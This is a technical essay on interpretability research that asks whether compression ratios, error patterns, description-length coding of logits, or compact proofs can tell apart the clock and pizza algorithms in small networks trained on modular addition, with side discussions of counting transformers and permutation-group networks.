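After the network had generalised, its LMN rose briefly from 15 to 20 before falling again. Liu and colleagues point out that these values equal 5 × 3 and 5 × 4, and that there are five digits. A network could treat the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) as four separate cases, or as three if it treats (0,1) and (1,0) as the same. Both rules give the same answers, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between them because they are almost equally good. The overall size of the weights showed no such change.

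If Liu and colleagues are right, a complexity measure distinguished two rules for the same function within a single network. But their only evidence is that two numbers match. It isn't obvious why the LMN should be 5 × 3 when five digits with three cases each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They also didn't examine the neurons to see whether the network ever used either rule.

### Two ways to count

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) provides a better-understood pair of algorithms. Its networks take a sequence of letters and output, for each letter, how often it occurs in the sequence. For A B D D B B, the output should be 1 3 2 2 3 3. Each network has a layer that mixes information between positions, followed by a layer of ReLU neurons.

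In relation-based counting, attention compares a letter with every letter in the sequence and gives matches a different weight from mismatches. All the embeddings share one component, and its total after mixing depends on the number of matches. The next layer needs only one hidden neuron to read that total.

In inventory-based counting, the mixing layer averages all the embeddings without comparing them. For the sequence above, the average contains 1/6 of A, 3/6 of B and 2/6 of D. To count the Bs, the network adds a B's own embedding to the average, which brings the amount of B to 1.5. The next layer has one neuron for each letter of the alphabet, so an alphabet of 32 letters needs 32 neurons. Each neuron subtracts 1 from its letter's amount. The B neuron outputs 0.5, and the others output 0 because their totals are negative. Multiplying 0.5 by the length of the sequence, 6, gives the correct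 count of 3.

Small details of the architecture determine which strategy is possible. Transformers usually apply softmax, which scales the attention weights so that they add up to 1. The total amount of the shared component is then the same for every sequence, so the model can't get the count from it. Adding a special marker at the start of the sequence solves this problem, because the marker's share of attention varies with the number of matches.

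Behrens and colleagues trained networks on sequences of ten letters from an alphabet of 32, with layer sizes from 1 to 128. With softmax and no marker, accuracy approached 100% only with about 32 or more hidden neurons. With the marker, a network with two hidden neurons reached 99.9%. The researchers then examined the attention weights and fed artificial mixtures of letters into the neurons, and the results agreed with the two strategies.

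A difference in the number of neurons doesn't settle which network is smaller overall. We can count the parameters each design needs if the embeddings have 32 entries and there are ten possible counts:

| Mixing layer | Strategy | Embeddings | Mixing | Neuron layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Inventory | 1,024 | 100 | 1,386 | 2,510 |
| Softmax attention | Inventory | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,386 | 4,458 |
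| Softmax attention with marker | Relation | 1,056 | 2,048 | 53 | 3,157 |

Relation-based counting needs fewer parameters than inventory-based counting if both networks use attention, but more if the inventory-based network uses fixed mixing weights. Compression could also change which one is smaller. In one of Behrens and colleagues' hand-built solutions, the attention matrices are diagonal, so pruning could remove nearly all of their entries.

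Behrens and colleagues set the sizes of their networks before training and didn't compress the networks afterwards. Their work shows that two algorithms for the same function can have very different minimum widths, but not that a compression ratio can identify the algorithm in a trained network.

A network with attention, a marker and 64 hidden neurons is large enough to use either relation-based or inventory-based counting. Behrens and colleagues couldn't tell which strategy such networks use, and some may combine them. Compression could help answer this question. If pruning reduced a 64-neuron network to two neurons with no loss of accuracy, inventory-based counting would be a very unlikely explanation. If pruning below 32 neurons reduced accuracy, we would learn less, since a relation-based network might spread its computation over many neurons.

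### How large must the difference be?

Size can separate two algorithms only if their minimal sizes differ by more than the variation among trained networks that run the same algorithm. At p = 53, Panickssery and Vaintrob's adding networks had LLCs within about 10% of each other. The table's extrapolated LLC is more than five times the rule's, so the two could be told apart even with much larger errors.

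Compressibility separates two algorithms most easily when their LLCs grow at different rates. With LLCs of 8p and 0.8p², the ratio is p/10, which grows with p. If the ratio is constant, increasing p doesn't make the algorithms easier to separate. Suppose two algorithms had LLCs of 8p and 8.4p, and networks running either one varied by 10%. The ranges would overlap at p = 53, where the typical values are 424 and 445, and would overlap by the same proportion at p = 530.

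Measurement errors also matter less when growth rates differ. A constant-factor error could hide a 5% gap between two algorithms, but it can't make quadratic growth look linear over a wide range. Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates were twice the theoretical value for one circle but still grew linearly. Lakkapragada trained networks that multiply two matrices to give a 100 × 100 product of rank r. The theory gives an LLC of ½r(200 − r), and his estimates followed a curve of the same shape about 13% lower.

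The clock and pizza algorithms don't have this advantage. Both store two coordinates for each number on each circle, so a network with m circles needs 2mp values for its inputs and about as many to compare the result with the possible answers. With four circles and p = 59, either algorithm needs about 944 values.

The algorithms differ in the step between these tables, where the clock multiplies and the pizza doubles an angle. The size of that step depends on the number of circles and the accuracy required, but there is no obvious reason for it to grow in proportion to p. If the step took 100 numbers for a clock and 300 for a pizza, the totals including the tables would be 1,044 and 1,244 at p = 59, a difference of 19%. At p = 590, they would be 9,540 and 9,740, a difference of 2%, so increasing p would make the algorithms harder to separate.

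The pizza might need more circles than the clock, because it gives weak scores to numbers on opposite sides of a circle. With five circles instead of four, its tables would be 25% larger at every p. But Yip and colleagues found that most of their pizza networks used between three and five circles, so the variation among pizzas could easily hide that difference. The LLC might not reflect it at all, since it was nearly the same for networks with four circles and networks with seven.

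## Do clock and pizza networks differ more than networks running one algorithm?

On current evidence, clock and pizza networks probably don't differ more in compressibility than networks running one algorithm do. In the one pair of networks that allows a comparison, the clock's embeddings compress up to about twice as far as the pizza's if every answer must stay correct, and equally far if a tenth of the answers may be wrong. Networks that appear to share an algorithm have differed by a factor of more than ten, depending on how researchers trained and pruned them. These numbers come from experiments designed for other purposes, so the comparison is rough.

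Compressed size can distinguish clock from pizza networks only if the gap between the two kinds is large compared with the variation among networks running the same algorithm. If clock networks typically compressed to 100 kilobytes and pizza networks to 120, a variation of 2 kilobytes within each kind would let size identify the algorithm, but a variation of 50 would not.

Published experiments that compress clock and pizza networks side by side are hard to find, and may not exist. Yip and colleagues come close, but they compress the explanation of how a pizza network's neurons work, not the weights of the two kinds of network.

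### Removing circles from the embeddings

Zhong and colleagues did something close to compression to look at each network's circles separately. They found the principal components of the trained embeddings in Model A (the pizza) and Model B (the clock), which are the directions in which each set of embeddings varies most. Each circle takes up two components. They then kept a few components, deleted the others and measured how often the network still added correctly.

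| Components kept | Circles | Pizza (Model A) | Clock (Model B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 32.8% | not reported |
| 6 | 3 | 91.4% | 100% |
| 12 | 6 | 100% | not reported |

The six circles in the last row are Model A's three main circles and their three accompanying pizzas, which help with numbers on opposite sides of a main circle. With only six components, the clock network still gets every sum right, while the pizza network gets about 300 of the 3,481 sums wrong.

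A footnote in the same paper instead gives 99.7% for Model A's three main circles, or about 10 wrong sums. An appendix also gives 99.7%, but for removing the three accompanying circles and keeping everything else. That would keep any small components outside the six circles, whereas keeping only the main circles' six components deletes them. This difference may explain the discrepancy, but Zhong and colleagues don't discuss it.

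We can work out how much storage these cuts save. The networks have width 128, so the embeddings contain 59 × 128 = 7,552 numbers. Low-rank factorisation with n components takes 59n + 128n = 187n numbers, if one of the two smaller matrices absorbs the components' strengths:

| Components kept | Numbers stored | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,122 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 2,244 | 3.4 |

If we accept 90% accuracy, six components are enough for both networks, giving each a ratio of 6.7. If every answer must be right, the clock network still has a ratio of 6.7, but the pizza network needs more than six components. Twelve are enough, giving it a ratio of 3.4.

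The true gap at 100% accuracy could be smaller or larger than this. Zhong and colleagues give no accuracies between six and twelve components, so the pizza network might need only eight, which would make its ratio 5.0. The clock network might need only four, which would raise its ratio to 10.1.

A different compressor could also remove most of the difference. Instead of storing six more components for the pizza network, it could list the 300 mistakes and their corrections. The list takes about 5,400 bits, at about 18 bits per correction, while the six components take about 35,900 bits, at 32 bits per number. Using the list raises the pizza network's ratio from 3.4 to 5.9 and keeps every answer correct.

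### Why the pizza might need more circles

In principle, neither algorithm needs three circles, because when p is odd, the right answer gets the highest score even with a single circle in both an ideal clock and an ideal pizza.

The clock and pizza algorithms differ in how much higher they score the right answer than the wrong ones. On one circle with p = 59, an ideal clock always scores the right answer 0.0057 above the closest wrong answers. In an ideal pizza, this margin shrinks to 0.00015 when the two input numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, so about 38 times less noise can make a wrong answer score highest.

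Extra circles help, but the pizza remains more fragile than the clock. With Model A's three main frequencies, the ideal clock scores the right answer at least 1.06 above any other. The ideal pizza's margin falls to 0.07 when the two input numbers differ by 26, because such numbers are far apart on all three circles. Adding accompanying pizzas at a tenth of the main circles' strength raises this margin to 0.18.

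The algorithms themselves could therefore cause a difference in compressibility. But these calculations concern tolerance for noise, and the amount of noise depends on how the network was trained. A pizza network with very little noise might need fewer circles than a noisy clock network.

### One pair of networks with different attention

We have only one network of each kind, so we can't tell whether the difference between them is typical. Two clock networks might differ just as much.

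The two networks also differ in their attention, and that alone could affect how much they can be compressed. A transformer's query and key matrices determine how strongly it attends to each symbol. Zhong and colleagues point out that these matrices are irrelevant when attention is constant.

The query and key matrices contain 32,768 of Model A's roughly 213,000 weights. Because the model's attention is constant, the loss doesn't depend on these weights, and weight decay shrinks them by 0.2% at each of 20,000 steps until they are almost exactly zero. Pruning could therefore delete 15% of Model A's weights without changing its output, but only because its designers fixed its attention. The same might not be true of a pizza network with ordinary attention.

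The embeddings are also a small part of the network. Storing twelve components instead of six takes 1,122 more numbers, about 0.5% of all the weights. Even a twofold gap in the embeddings could be too small to notice in a ratio for the whole network, unless the other layers showed a similar gap.

### Changing a circuit's size through training

To judge the gap between clock and pizza networks, we need to know how much networks running the same algorithm differ. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 31 and found that small changes to the training method greatly changed how many neurons the networks used. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and no attention. According to the researchers' checks, all the networks that learned to add ran the same wave-based algorithm, and none ran the pizza algorithm.

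During training, each neuron receives a learning signal that changes its incoming weights. Sager and colleagues call the size of this signal the neuron's credit. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, so a neuron that gets little credit ends up contributing almost nothing. With their ordinary training method, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first layer were nearly unused by the end.

They then gave every neuron in that layer the same credit. If three neurons have credits of 6, 2 and 1, for example, this method rescales each signal to the average, 3, without changing its direction. This keeps neurons in use that would otherwise have gradually gone unused.

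To measure the effect, they calculated an effective number of neurons,

N = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²,

where aⱼ is the overall size of neuron j's outgoing weights. Four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 1 and 1 give N = 4. If the sizes are 1, 1, 0 and 0, N is 2, and if they are 3, 1, 0 and 0, it is 1.6. Ordinary training produced about 154 effective neurons, and equal credit produced about 254.

A further test showed why this happens. Adam, the optimiser that turned the signals into weight changes, largely cancels out any constant rescaling of its input. The effect depends on how large a neuron's credit is compared with its weight decay. When Sager and colleagues rescaled only the decay, the effective number of neurons was again 99% of the layer, but it was only 57% when they rescaled the credit and decay together.

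The intervention also worked on networks that had already learned to add. After the researchers switched a trained network to equal credit, its effective number of neurons rose from 60% of the layer to more than 95% within 300 passes through the training data, while accuracy on held-out sums stayed above 98%. The number of neurons a network uses can therefore change a lot while it still adds correctly.

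### How much of that difference does pruning detect?

Sager and colleagues next removed neurons from the first layer, starting with those that had the smallest outgoing weights. The ordinary networks could lose 62% of these neurons before accuracy on held-out sums fell below 90%, while the equal-credit networks could lose only 20%. The compression ratios for this layer are therefore 2.6 and 1.25.

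The equal-credit networks started with slightly lower accuracy, 97.6% compared with 99.5%, so they had less to lose before falling to 95%. The comparison is fairer in wider networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, where both kinds started at 99.8%. The researchers also trained networks in which each first-layer neuron had an adjustable multiplier, called a gain, that weight decay could shrink. These networks started at 97.2%. The table gives the average number of first-layer neurons each kind needed to keep 95% accuracy.

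| Training method | Kept by magnitude pruning | Kept by greedy pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 143 | 73 |
| Equal credit | 1,692 | 171 |
| Decaying gain | 18 | 18 |

With magnitude pruning, this layer's ratio is about 14 in the ordinary networks, 1.2 in the equal-credit networks, and about 114 in the networks with a decaying gain. The ordinary networks' ratio is almost twelve times that of the equal-credit networks, although both appear to use the same algorithm and are equally accurate.

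Much of the twelvefold difference comes from the pruning method. Equal credit makes the neurons' outgoing weights similar in size, so size is a poor guide to which neurons matter. Greedy pruning doesn't rely on size, so it finds much smaller circuits in the equal-credit networks, which reduces the difference to about 2.3-fold.

But greedy pruning doesn't eliminate the difference. Across five random seeds, it kept 33 to 98 neurons in the ordinary networks and 138 to 229 in the equal-credit networks. When Sager and colleagues instead let each network lose two percentage points from its own starting accuracy, the averages were 97 and 252.

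Those five networks needed from 33 to 98 neurons, even though they had the same size and training method. So if we found a threefold difference between one clock and one pizza, we couldn't assume that the algorithm caused it.

A compression ratio also depends on the network's original width. With ordinary training, greedy pruning kept an average of 70 neurons in layers of 256 and 73 in layers of 2,048. The compressed circuits were almost the same size, but the ratios were 3.7 and 28. For networks of different widths, we should compare the compressed sizes instead of the ratios.

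### A smaller spread with a different optimiser

The spread may be smaller among networks like those of Zhong and colleagues, who trained with AdamW. This version of Adam applies weight decay separately from the learning signal, so credit has less influence on which neurons stay in use.

Sager and colleagues also tested AdamW. In layers of 256 neurons, greedy pruning kept 67 to 96 neurons with ordinary credit and 71 to 171 with equal credit, so the ranges overlapped. In a transformer based on Nanda and colleagues' design, equal credit did not change the effective number of neurons, which was already 95.5% of the layer.

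We therefore can't apply the twelvefold difference to every clock or pizza network. If we know exactly how a network was trained, we need to consider only the variation between random seeds. If we know nothing about its training, we also have to allow for different optimisers, kinds of weight decay and architectures.

### The effect of the starting weights

Manning-Coe and colleagues found large differences in compressibility after changing the size of the starting weights. Scaling up the starting weights made grokking more likely. This let them compare grokking with what they call steady learning, where a network generalises without a long delay, while keeping the data, architecture and regularisation the same.

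Both kinds of network learned the waves that the clock and pizza algorithms use. To measure how closely each neuron was tuned to one frequency, the researchers broke its weights down into waves and calculated an inverse participation ratio. A neuron that uses a single wave scores 1, one that splits its weight equally between the sine and cosine of one frequency scores 1/2, and one that spreads it evenly over ten waves scores 1/10. The average was 0.43 for the grokked networks and 0.53 for the steady learners, so most neurons in both were fairly well tuned.

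However, some of the steady learners compressed much further. Smaller starting weights made the steady learners more compressible and raised their final training loss. The relationship between compressibility and training loss was nearly linear. Among the networks that grokked, the size of the starting weights did not significantly affect compressibility.

This trade-off also depended on the batch size, the number of examples the network processes before each weight change. Increasing the batch size from 64 to 200 made the trade-off disappear.

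The highest compression came from combining small starting weights with ten times as much weight decay. Manning-Coe and colleagues could then delete 95% of a network's weights and lose only 5% accuracy, a compression ratio of 20. They describe this as 25-fold compression because their pruning score averages over all levels of damage. In these runs, reducing the starting weights from twice the usual size to the usual size cut the share of weights needed for 95% accuracy from about 32% to 5%.

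Their abstract describes the result as five times the compression of grokked networks, but the body of the paper compares it with the highest compression in the main experiments, which used less weight decay. Some of the fivefold difference therefore comes from weight decay rather than the absence of grokking.

It is also unclear whether the most compressible networks still ran the same algorithm. Manning-Coe and colleagues compared the waves the networks used but didn't test whether the networks were clocks or pizzas. In the extreme case, the average inverse participation ratio fell by almost a factor of ten, so most neurons were no longer tuned to a single frequency. With 30% more weight decay, the networks didn't learn at all. We therefore shouldn't count the full 25-fold figure as spread within one algorithm.

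Compressibility also changes during a single training run. In the grokking example, the pruning score peaked soon after the network generalised, at 67% above its later steady value. In the steady-learning example, it peaked at 50% above the steady value. Manning-Coe and colleagues saw a temporary peak in all their modular addition runs. Stopping the same run at different times could therefore give quite different ratios.

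The spread depends on the measure as well as the training. For example, the LLC had no clear relationship with the pruning score in these networks, and Panickssery and Vaintrob found that it was nearly the same for networks with four and seven circles. A measure with little spread could detect a small gap between clocks and pizzas if it responds to the difference between them.

### How often would a guess be right?

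We could calculate how often a compression measurement would identify the algorithm if we knew the distance δ between the average measurements for clocks and pizzas and the standard deviation σ within each group. We assume that the measurements in each group follow a normal distribution, that σ is the same for both groups, and that clocks and pizzas are equally common.

The best strategy is to choose the algorithm whose average is closer to the measurement. The dividing line lies halfway between the averages, at a distance of δ/2 from each. A guess is wrong only if a network falls on the far side of that line, so the probability of being right is

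Φ(δ/2σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than x standard deviations above its average. The table gives some illustrative values, not estimates for real clocks and pizzas.

| Gap between averages | Probability of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 60% |
| 1σ | 69% |
| 2σ | 84% |
| 3σ | 93% |

With a gap of 0.5σ, measuring compressibility is only a little better than guessing. With a gap of 3σ, it would be a useful quick check but still wrong about one time in 15.

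This calculation should probably use the logarithm of the compression ratio, because changes in training tend to multiply the ratio rather than add to it. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 2 to 4 is the same size as the step from 10 to 20.

If pizzas needed twice as many neurons as clocks, how reliably we could tell them apart would depend on the spread, σ. Sager and colleagues' ordinary networks give a rough value for it. At width 2,048, their greedily pruned circuits ranged from 33 to 98 neurons, and with that much spread we would guess the algorithm correctly about 77% of the time. At width 256, the circuits ranged only from 63 to 81 neurons, and we would guess correctly more than 99% of the time. Five networks are too few to measure σ accurately, though, and nobody has shown that pizzas need twice as many neurons.

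The two algorithms may also not be equally common. Suppose we know from a network's attention rate that it has a 90% chance of being a clock. We could always guess "clock" and be right 90% of the time without measuring compressibility. With a gap of 0.5σ, measuring it would hardly improve accuracy, because almost no result would be strong enough to change the guess. With a gap of 3σ, accuracy would rise to about 97%.

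Comparing two large groups of networks can reveal a difference in average compressibility that is too small to classify a single network. If the averages for clocks and pizzas differed by 0.5σ, a standard statistical test on 63 of each would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Someone who used compressibility to classify a single network would still be wrong 40% of the time.

### How to measure the real gap and spread

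A controlled experiment could measure δ and σ. Researchers would train many transformers that differ only in their random seeds, identify which are clocks and which are pizzas without using compression, and then compress every network in the same way.

Saved networks already exist for a small trial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* analyses Zhong and colleagues' saved Model A and a clock transformer. Compressing one network of each kind would be a useful test of the method, but one pair isn't enough to measure how much networks running the same algorithm vary.

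In the main experiment, every network would have the same width, optimiser, weight decay, training length and attention rate. The attention rate would be near the boundary where both algorithms should appear. Neither the clock nor the pizza networks would have query and key matrices that are useless by design. The researchers would use only networks that answer all 3,481 sums correctly and apply the same accuracy tolerance to each.

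Researchers could sort the networks into clocks and pizzas using gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two algorithms, so they would need a separate group. Leaving them out would make clocks and pizzas look easier to distinguish than they are.

The experiment would require training more networks than it finally compares, because only 34.31% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. At that rate, getting 126 circular networks would take about 367 successful runs, plus extra runs to replace any hybrids. This seems manageable for such small networks. The original project used the equivalent of 226 days on a single graphics processor, and the researchers expected a replication to need much less.

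The researchers should compress each network with several methods, including greedy pruning, factorisation and rounding. For each method, they could calculate δ and σ from the logarithms of the compressed sizes. They should choose the dividing line using one set of networks and test it on another, because a line may fit the first set well partly by chance.

Finally, they could repeat the experiment with different optimisers, starting weights and widths. Suppose a compressibility cutoff classified 93% of networks correctly when they all came from one training method, but only 60% when the method changed. Compressibility would then be useful for comparing networks trained in a known way, but a poor way to identify the algorithm in a network whose training is unknown.

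## Can compression identify the algorithm if more than the ratio is recorded?

Recording more than the compression ratio can often identify the algorithm, if we already have a list of candidates. Model A, which uses the pizza algorithm, and Model B, which uses the clock algorithm, can have the same compression ratio at a loose tolerance. But when Zhong and colleagues compressed the embeddings further, the two networks got different sums wrong. The pizza formula also predicts Model A's logits far better than the clock formula does. We can also compress the explanation of a network instead of its weights, and compare rival explanations by how short a proof each one allows. These methods only choose among the candidates we supply, so they can miss an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

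### Where the errors fall

Suppose two compressed networks each get 90% of sums right, but one makes mistakes all over the table of sums and the other fails on every pair of numbers that differ by 26. The second network's pattern of errors needs an explanation.

Zhong and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they kept only one circle in each network's embeddings, which compressed the embeddings from 7,552 numbers to 374. Model A's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

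The formulas for the logits predict both results. The pizza's logit is the clock's, cos(w(a + b − c)), multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which determines how large a lead the right answer has. For Model A's three main frequencies, this extra factor takes these values:

| Difference between a and b | Frequency 3 | Frequency 17 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
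| 26 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

If we keep only the frequency-17 circle, numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite each other, and the right answer's lead shrinks to 3% of its full size. An ideal pizza would still get these sums right, but in a trained network, small errors in the weights and in the angle-doubling step can easily exceed that lead. All 59 pairs with the same a − b have the same lead, so they tend to fail together. We can also identify the circle we kept from the difference at which pairs fail, which is 10 for frequency 3, 26 for frequency 17 and 2 for frequency 44.

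The clock's logit doesn't have the extra factor, so numbers that differ by 26 are no harder to add than numbers that differ by 7.

After Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle, Model B's logits varied with a + b, which the clock's formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network adds the angles almost perfectly, so all pairs with the same sum arrive at the same point, but that the final scoring step is imperfect. If so, a damaged clock's mistakes should depend on the answer. For example, it might get every pair that adds up to 20 wrong and every pair that adds up to 21 right.

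To use this on other networks, we could record which sums fail after compression and check how well a − b and a + b each predict the failures. The pattern of failures would depend on how the network is compressed. Keeping only one circle deletes its accompanying pizza, which exposes the weakness on opposite numbers. In Yip and colleagues' pizza networks, most neurons have their own correcting wave, so pruning some neurons would leave the others' corrections intact and might produce errors that are harder to recognise.

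### Coding the logits with a formula

Another approach uses each candidate formula as a compressor. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a network's 205,379 logits, rounded to a fixed precision. If the receiver already has a formula that predicts them, the sender only has to transmit corrections, and smaller corrections take fewer bits.

An efficient code spends −log₂ q bits on a value to which it gives probability q. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) uses this relation to turn a network's prediction loss into a code length. Suppose the corrections follow a normal distribution with variance v and we round them to steps of size Δ. The average cost of a correction is then about

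½ log₂(2πe·v) − log₂ Δ bits.

If we code the same logits with two formulas, everything except v cancels, and the second formula saves

½ log₂(v₁/v₂) bits per logit.

Zhong and colleagues supply the variances for Model A. They isolated its first circle, scaled the logits to a variance of 1 and measured how much of that variance each formula explained.

| Formula | Variance explained | Variance left over | Bits saved per logit, compared with no formula |
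|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 75.41% | 0.2459 | 1.0 |
| Pizza | 99.18% | 0.0082 | 3.5 |

The pizza formula saves ½ log₂(0.2459/0.0082), or about 2.5, bits per logit compared with the clock formula. Over all the logits, that comes to about 504,000 bits. The saving per logit is almost the same for the other two main circles.

This is model selection by minimum description length. In the notation of *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), the two-part code for a model M and data D has length L(M) + L(D | M). This method selects the pizza formula because its code is shorter. The extra factor adds only 160 bits to L(M).

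This comparison holds even if the corrections aren't normally distributed, because the average code length with this code depends only on the average squared correction. But a code that used patterns among the corrections could compress them further. If we code Model A with the clock formula, the corrections vary regularly with a − b, and a code that used this regularity would in effect add the missing pizza factor to the clock formula. The logits are also closely related to one another, so we shouldn't treat 504,000 bits as that much independent evidence.

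### A good fit with the wrong formula

If we had tried only the clock formula on Model A, we might have been satisfied with 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* warns in an appendix against relying on a fit to one formula. Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from each formula and found that the clock waves explained 0.81 of the variance in the pizza logits, and vice versa.

We can derive this overlap from the formulas. They differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which has an average of 2/π and an average square of ½ over all pairs. The share of variance that one formula explains in the other is therefore

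(2/π)² / ½ = 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

Sager and colleagues therefore tested how much adding the pizza waves improves a fit that already contains the clock waves. For an artificial pizza, adding them raised the share of variance explained by 0.19, which is exactly the share the clock waves had missed. For pure noise, the increase was 0.001, because extra terms always fit something. For the trained networks, it was at most 0.0012. These networks also had high distance irrelevance, so Sager and colleagues concluded that none of them ran the pizza algorithm.

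The code-length calculation gives the same answer for their ordinary networks. The clock waves explain 57% of the variance in these, so a gain of 0.0012 in the fraction explained saves about 0.002 bits per logit, or 60 bits over the 29,791 logits of a network that adds modulo 31. The pizza fit must specify at least 15 more coefficients, one for each frequency. At the usual estimate of ½ log₂ n bits per coefficient, where n is the number of logits, these take about 110 bits, which is more than the pizza terms save.

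Comparing both formulas can still mislead us if we look only at the network's final logits. In Yip and colleagues' main pizza network, the clock formula explains 98% of the variance of these logits and the pizza formula explains 86%. The clock formula would compress the logits better by 1.4 bits per logit, even though the network has constant attention.

The reason is the correcting wave. As the difference between a and b changes, with x = w(a − b), the pizza's extra factor rises and falls like this:

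|cos(x/2)| = 0.64 + 0.42 cos x − 0.08 cos 2x + …

The correction adds a multiple of −cos x. At the right strength, it cancels the largest ripple and leaves a nearly constant factor of about 0.64. The logits then follow the clock's formula almost perfectly, even though the network computed them with absolute values.

Yip and colleagues found the pizza algorithm by looking inside the layer. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, so they could isolate the absolute-value part's contribution to the logits. The pizza formula explains 99% of the variance in that contribution, and the clock formula explains 85%. A code built from a formula therefore identifies the formula that best fits the values we transmit. To learn about intermediate steps, we have to transmit intermediate values too.

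### Compressing the explanation

A good explanation of a network should also make the network easier to check. Without knowing anything about how it works, we have to run it on every input to find out how often it is right. But if we know that it treats many inputs alike, we can check one of them and draw conclusions about the rest.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this idea into a measurement. They convert an explanation into a computer-assisted proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number. They score the proof on its length, which they estimate by counting arithmetic operations, and its tightness, which is how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true one. They assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so a wrong explanation can lead to a weak guarantee but not a false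 one.

Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks work by attending much more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. When a number increases by 1, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4.

There are about 16.8 million possible lists, but the explanation makes it unnecessary to check them all. For example, if a network gets 50, 7, 7, 30 and 50, 12, 12, 30 right, along with a few similar lists, it must also get 50, 7, 12, 30 right. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, including these three:

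| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the structure of the attention and copying steps | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely, which suggests that tightness measures something about the explanation's accuracy.

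The main obstacle is noise in the matrices that the attention step multiplies. Each matrix consists of one strong pattern plus small irregularities, which mostly don't reinforce each other in the real network. Verifying this would take a lot of computation, so the proof has to assume that they do. The resulting error bound can be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which can make the guarantee useless even when the explanation is correct.

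*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple an explanation is, whatever method produced it. Compact proofs might therefore distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm.

### A short check of the pizza's ReLU layer

Yip and colleagues applied this standard to the hardest part of the pizza algorithm, the layer of ReLU neurons that doubles the midpoint's angle. Running the 512 neurons in their main network on all 3,481 sums takes about 1.8 million neuron evaluations. They wanted to bound the layer's error in a single pass through its weights instead.

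This is possible because, on their account, the layer performs numerical integration, with one rectangle under the curve per neuron. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the area of a rectangle of width d, centred on its neuron's angle, differs from the true area of its strip by at most d²/2. Adding up these limits bounds the total error for every pair of inputs. With 128 evenly spaced neurons on a circle, the bound would be about 18% of the integral's typical size.

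Real neurons are less evenly spaced, and their outgoing angles are not exactly twice their incoming ones. For the four circles in the main network, the bounds range from 48% to 70%, while the actual errors are 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% is still informative, because replacing the layer's output with zero would give an error of 100%. In the other networks where the explanation fitted well, the median bound was about 47%.

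The gap between the bound and the error also shows that Yip and colleagues' explanation lacks an efficient way to calculate how much its mistakes cancel. The sum is too high where rectangles overlap and too low where they leave gaps, so the mistakes partly offset each other.

Their result supports the numerical-integration account of this layer, but it doesn't guarantee anything about how often the whole network is right. They also didn't try to derive a bound from the clock account. Comparing the two would be worthwhile, because they should lead to proofs of different lengths. For an ideal clock, a proof needs to calculate the right answer's lead only once. For an ideal pizza, it needs 30 cases, one for each distance between the inputs from 0 to 29. Both are far fewer than 3,481. But if we used the clock account on a network with a pizza's logits, the proof would have to allow for large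 departures from the clock formula, which would weaken its guarantee.

### Three accounts of the same networks

Researchers have already run a contest of this kind on a related task. Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set into a third. Another group operation combines two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects by performing one after the other, which always produces a third reordering.

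*A Toy Model of Universality* and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (both 2023) examined networks that had learned this task and disagreed about how the networks worked. According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, the network represents each reordering as a matrix and uses its ReLU neurons to multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* recreated the set-up and concluded instead that neurons respond to families of reorderings. For example, a neuron might be inactive whenever the combined reordering moves object 2 to place 4, and otherwise raise the scores of all reorderings that don't move object 2 there.

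*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third account that combines elements of both. In this account, the network learns a small set of points that the reorderings shuffle among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points. In an ideal network of this kind, the right answer leads by the same margin on every input. A proof can therefore use a single run of the ideal network and a bound on how far the real one departs from it.

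They trained 100 networks and compared the guarantees.

| Account | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None (run every input) | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Families of reorderings | 0% | not reported |
| Shuffled points | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks actually departed from the account, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron. In the 55 networks without such departures, the guarantee averaged 91.7%.

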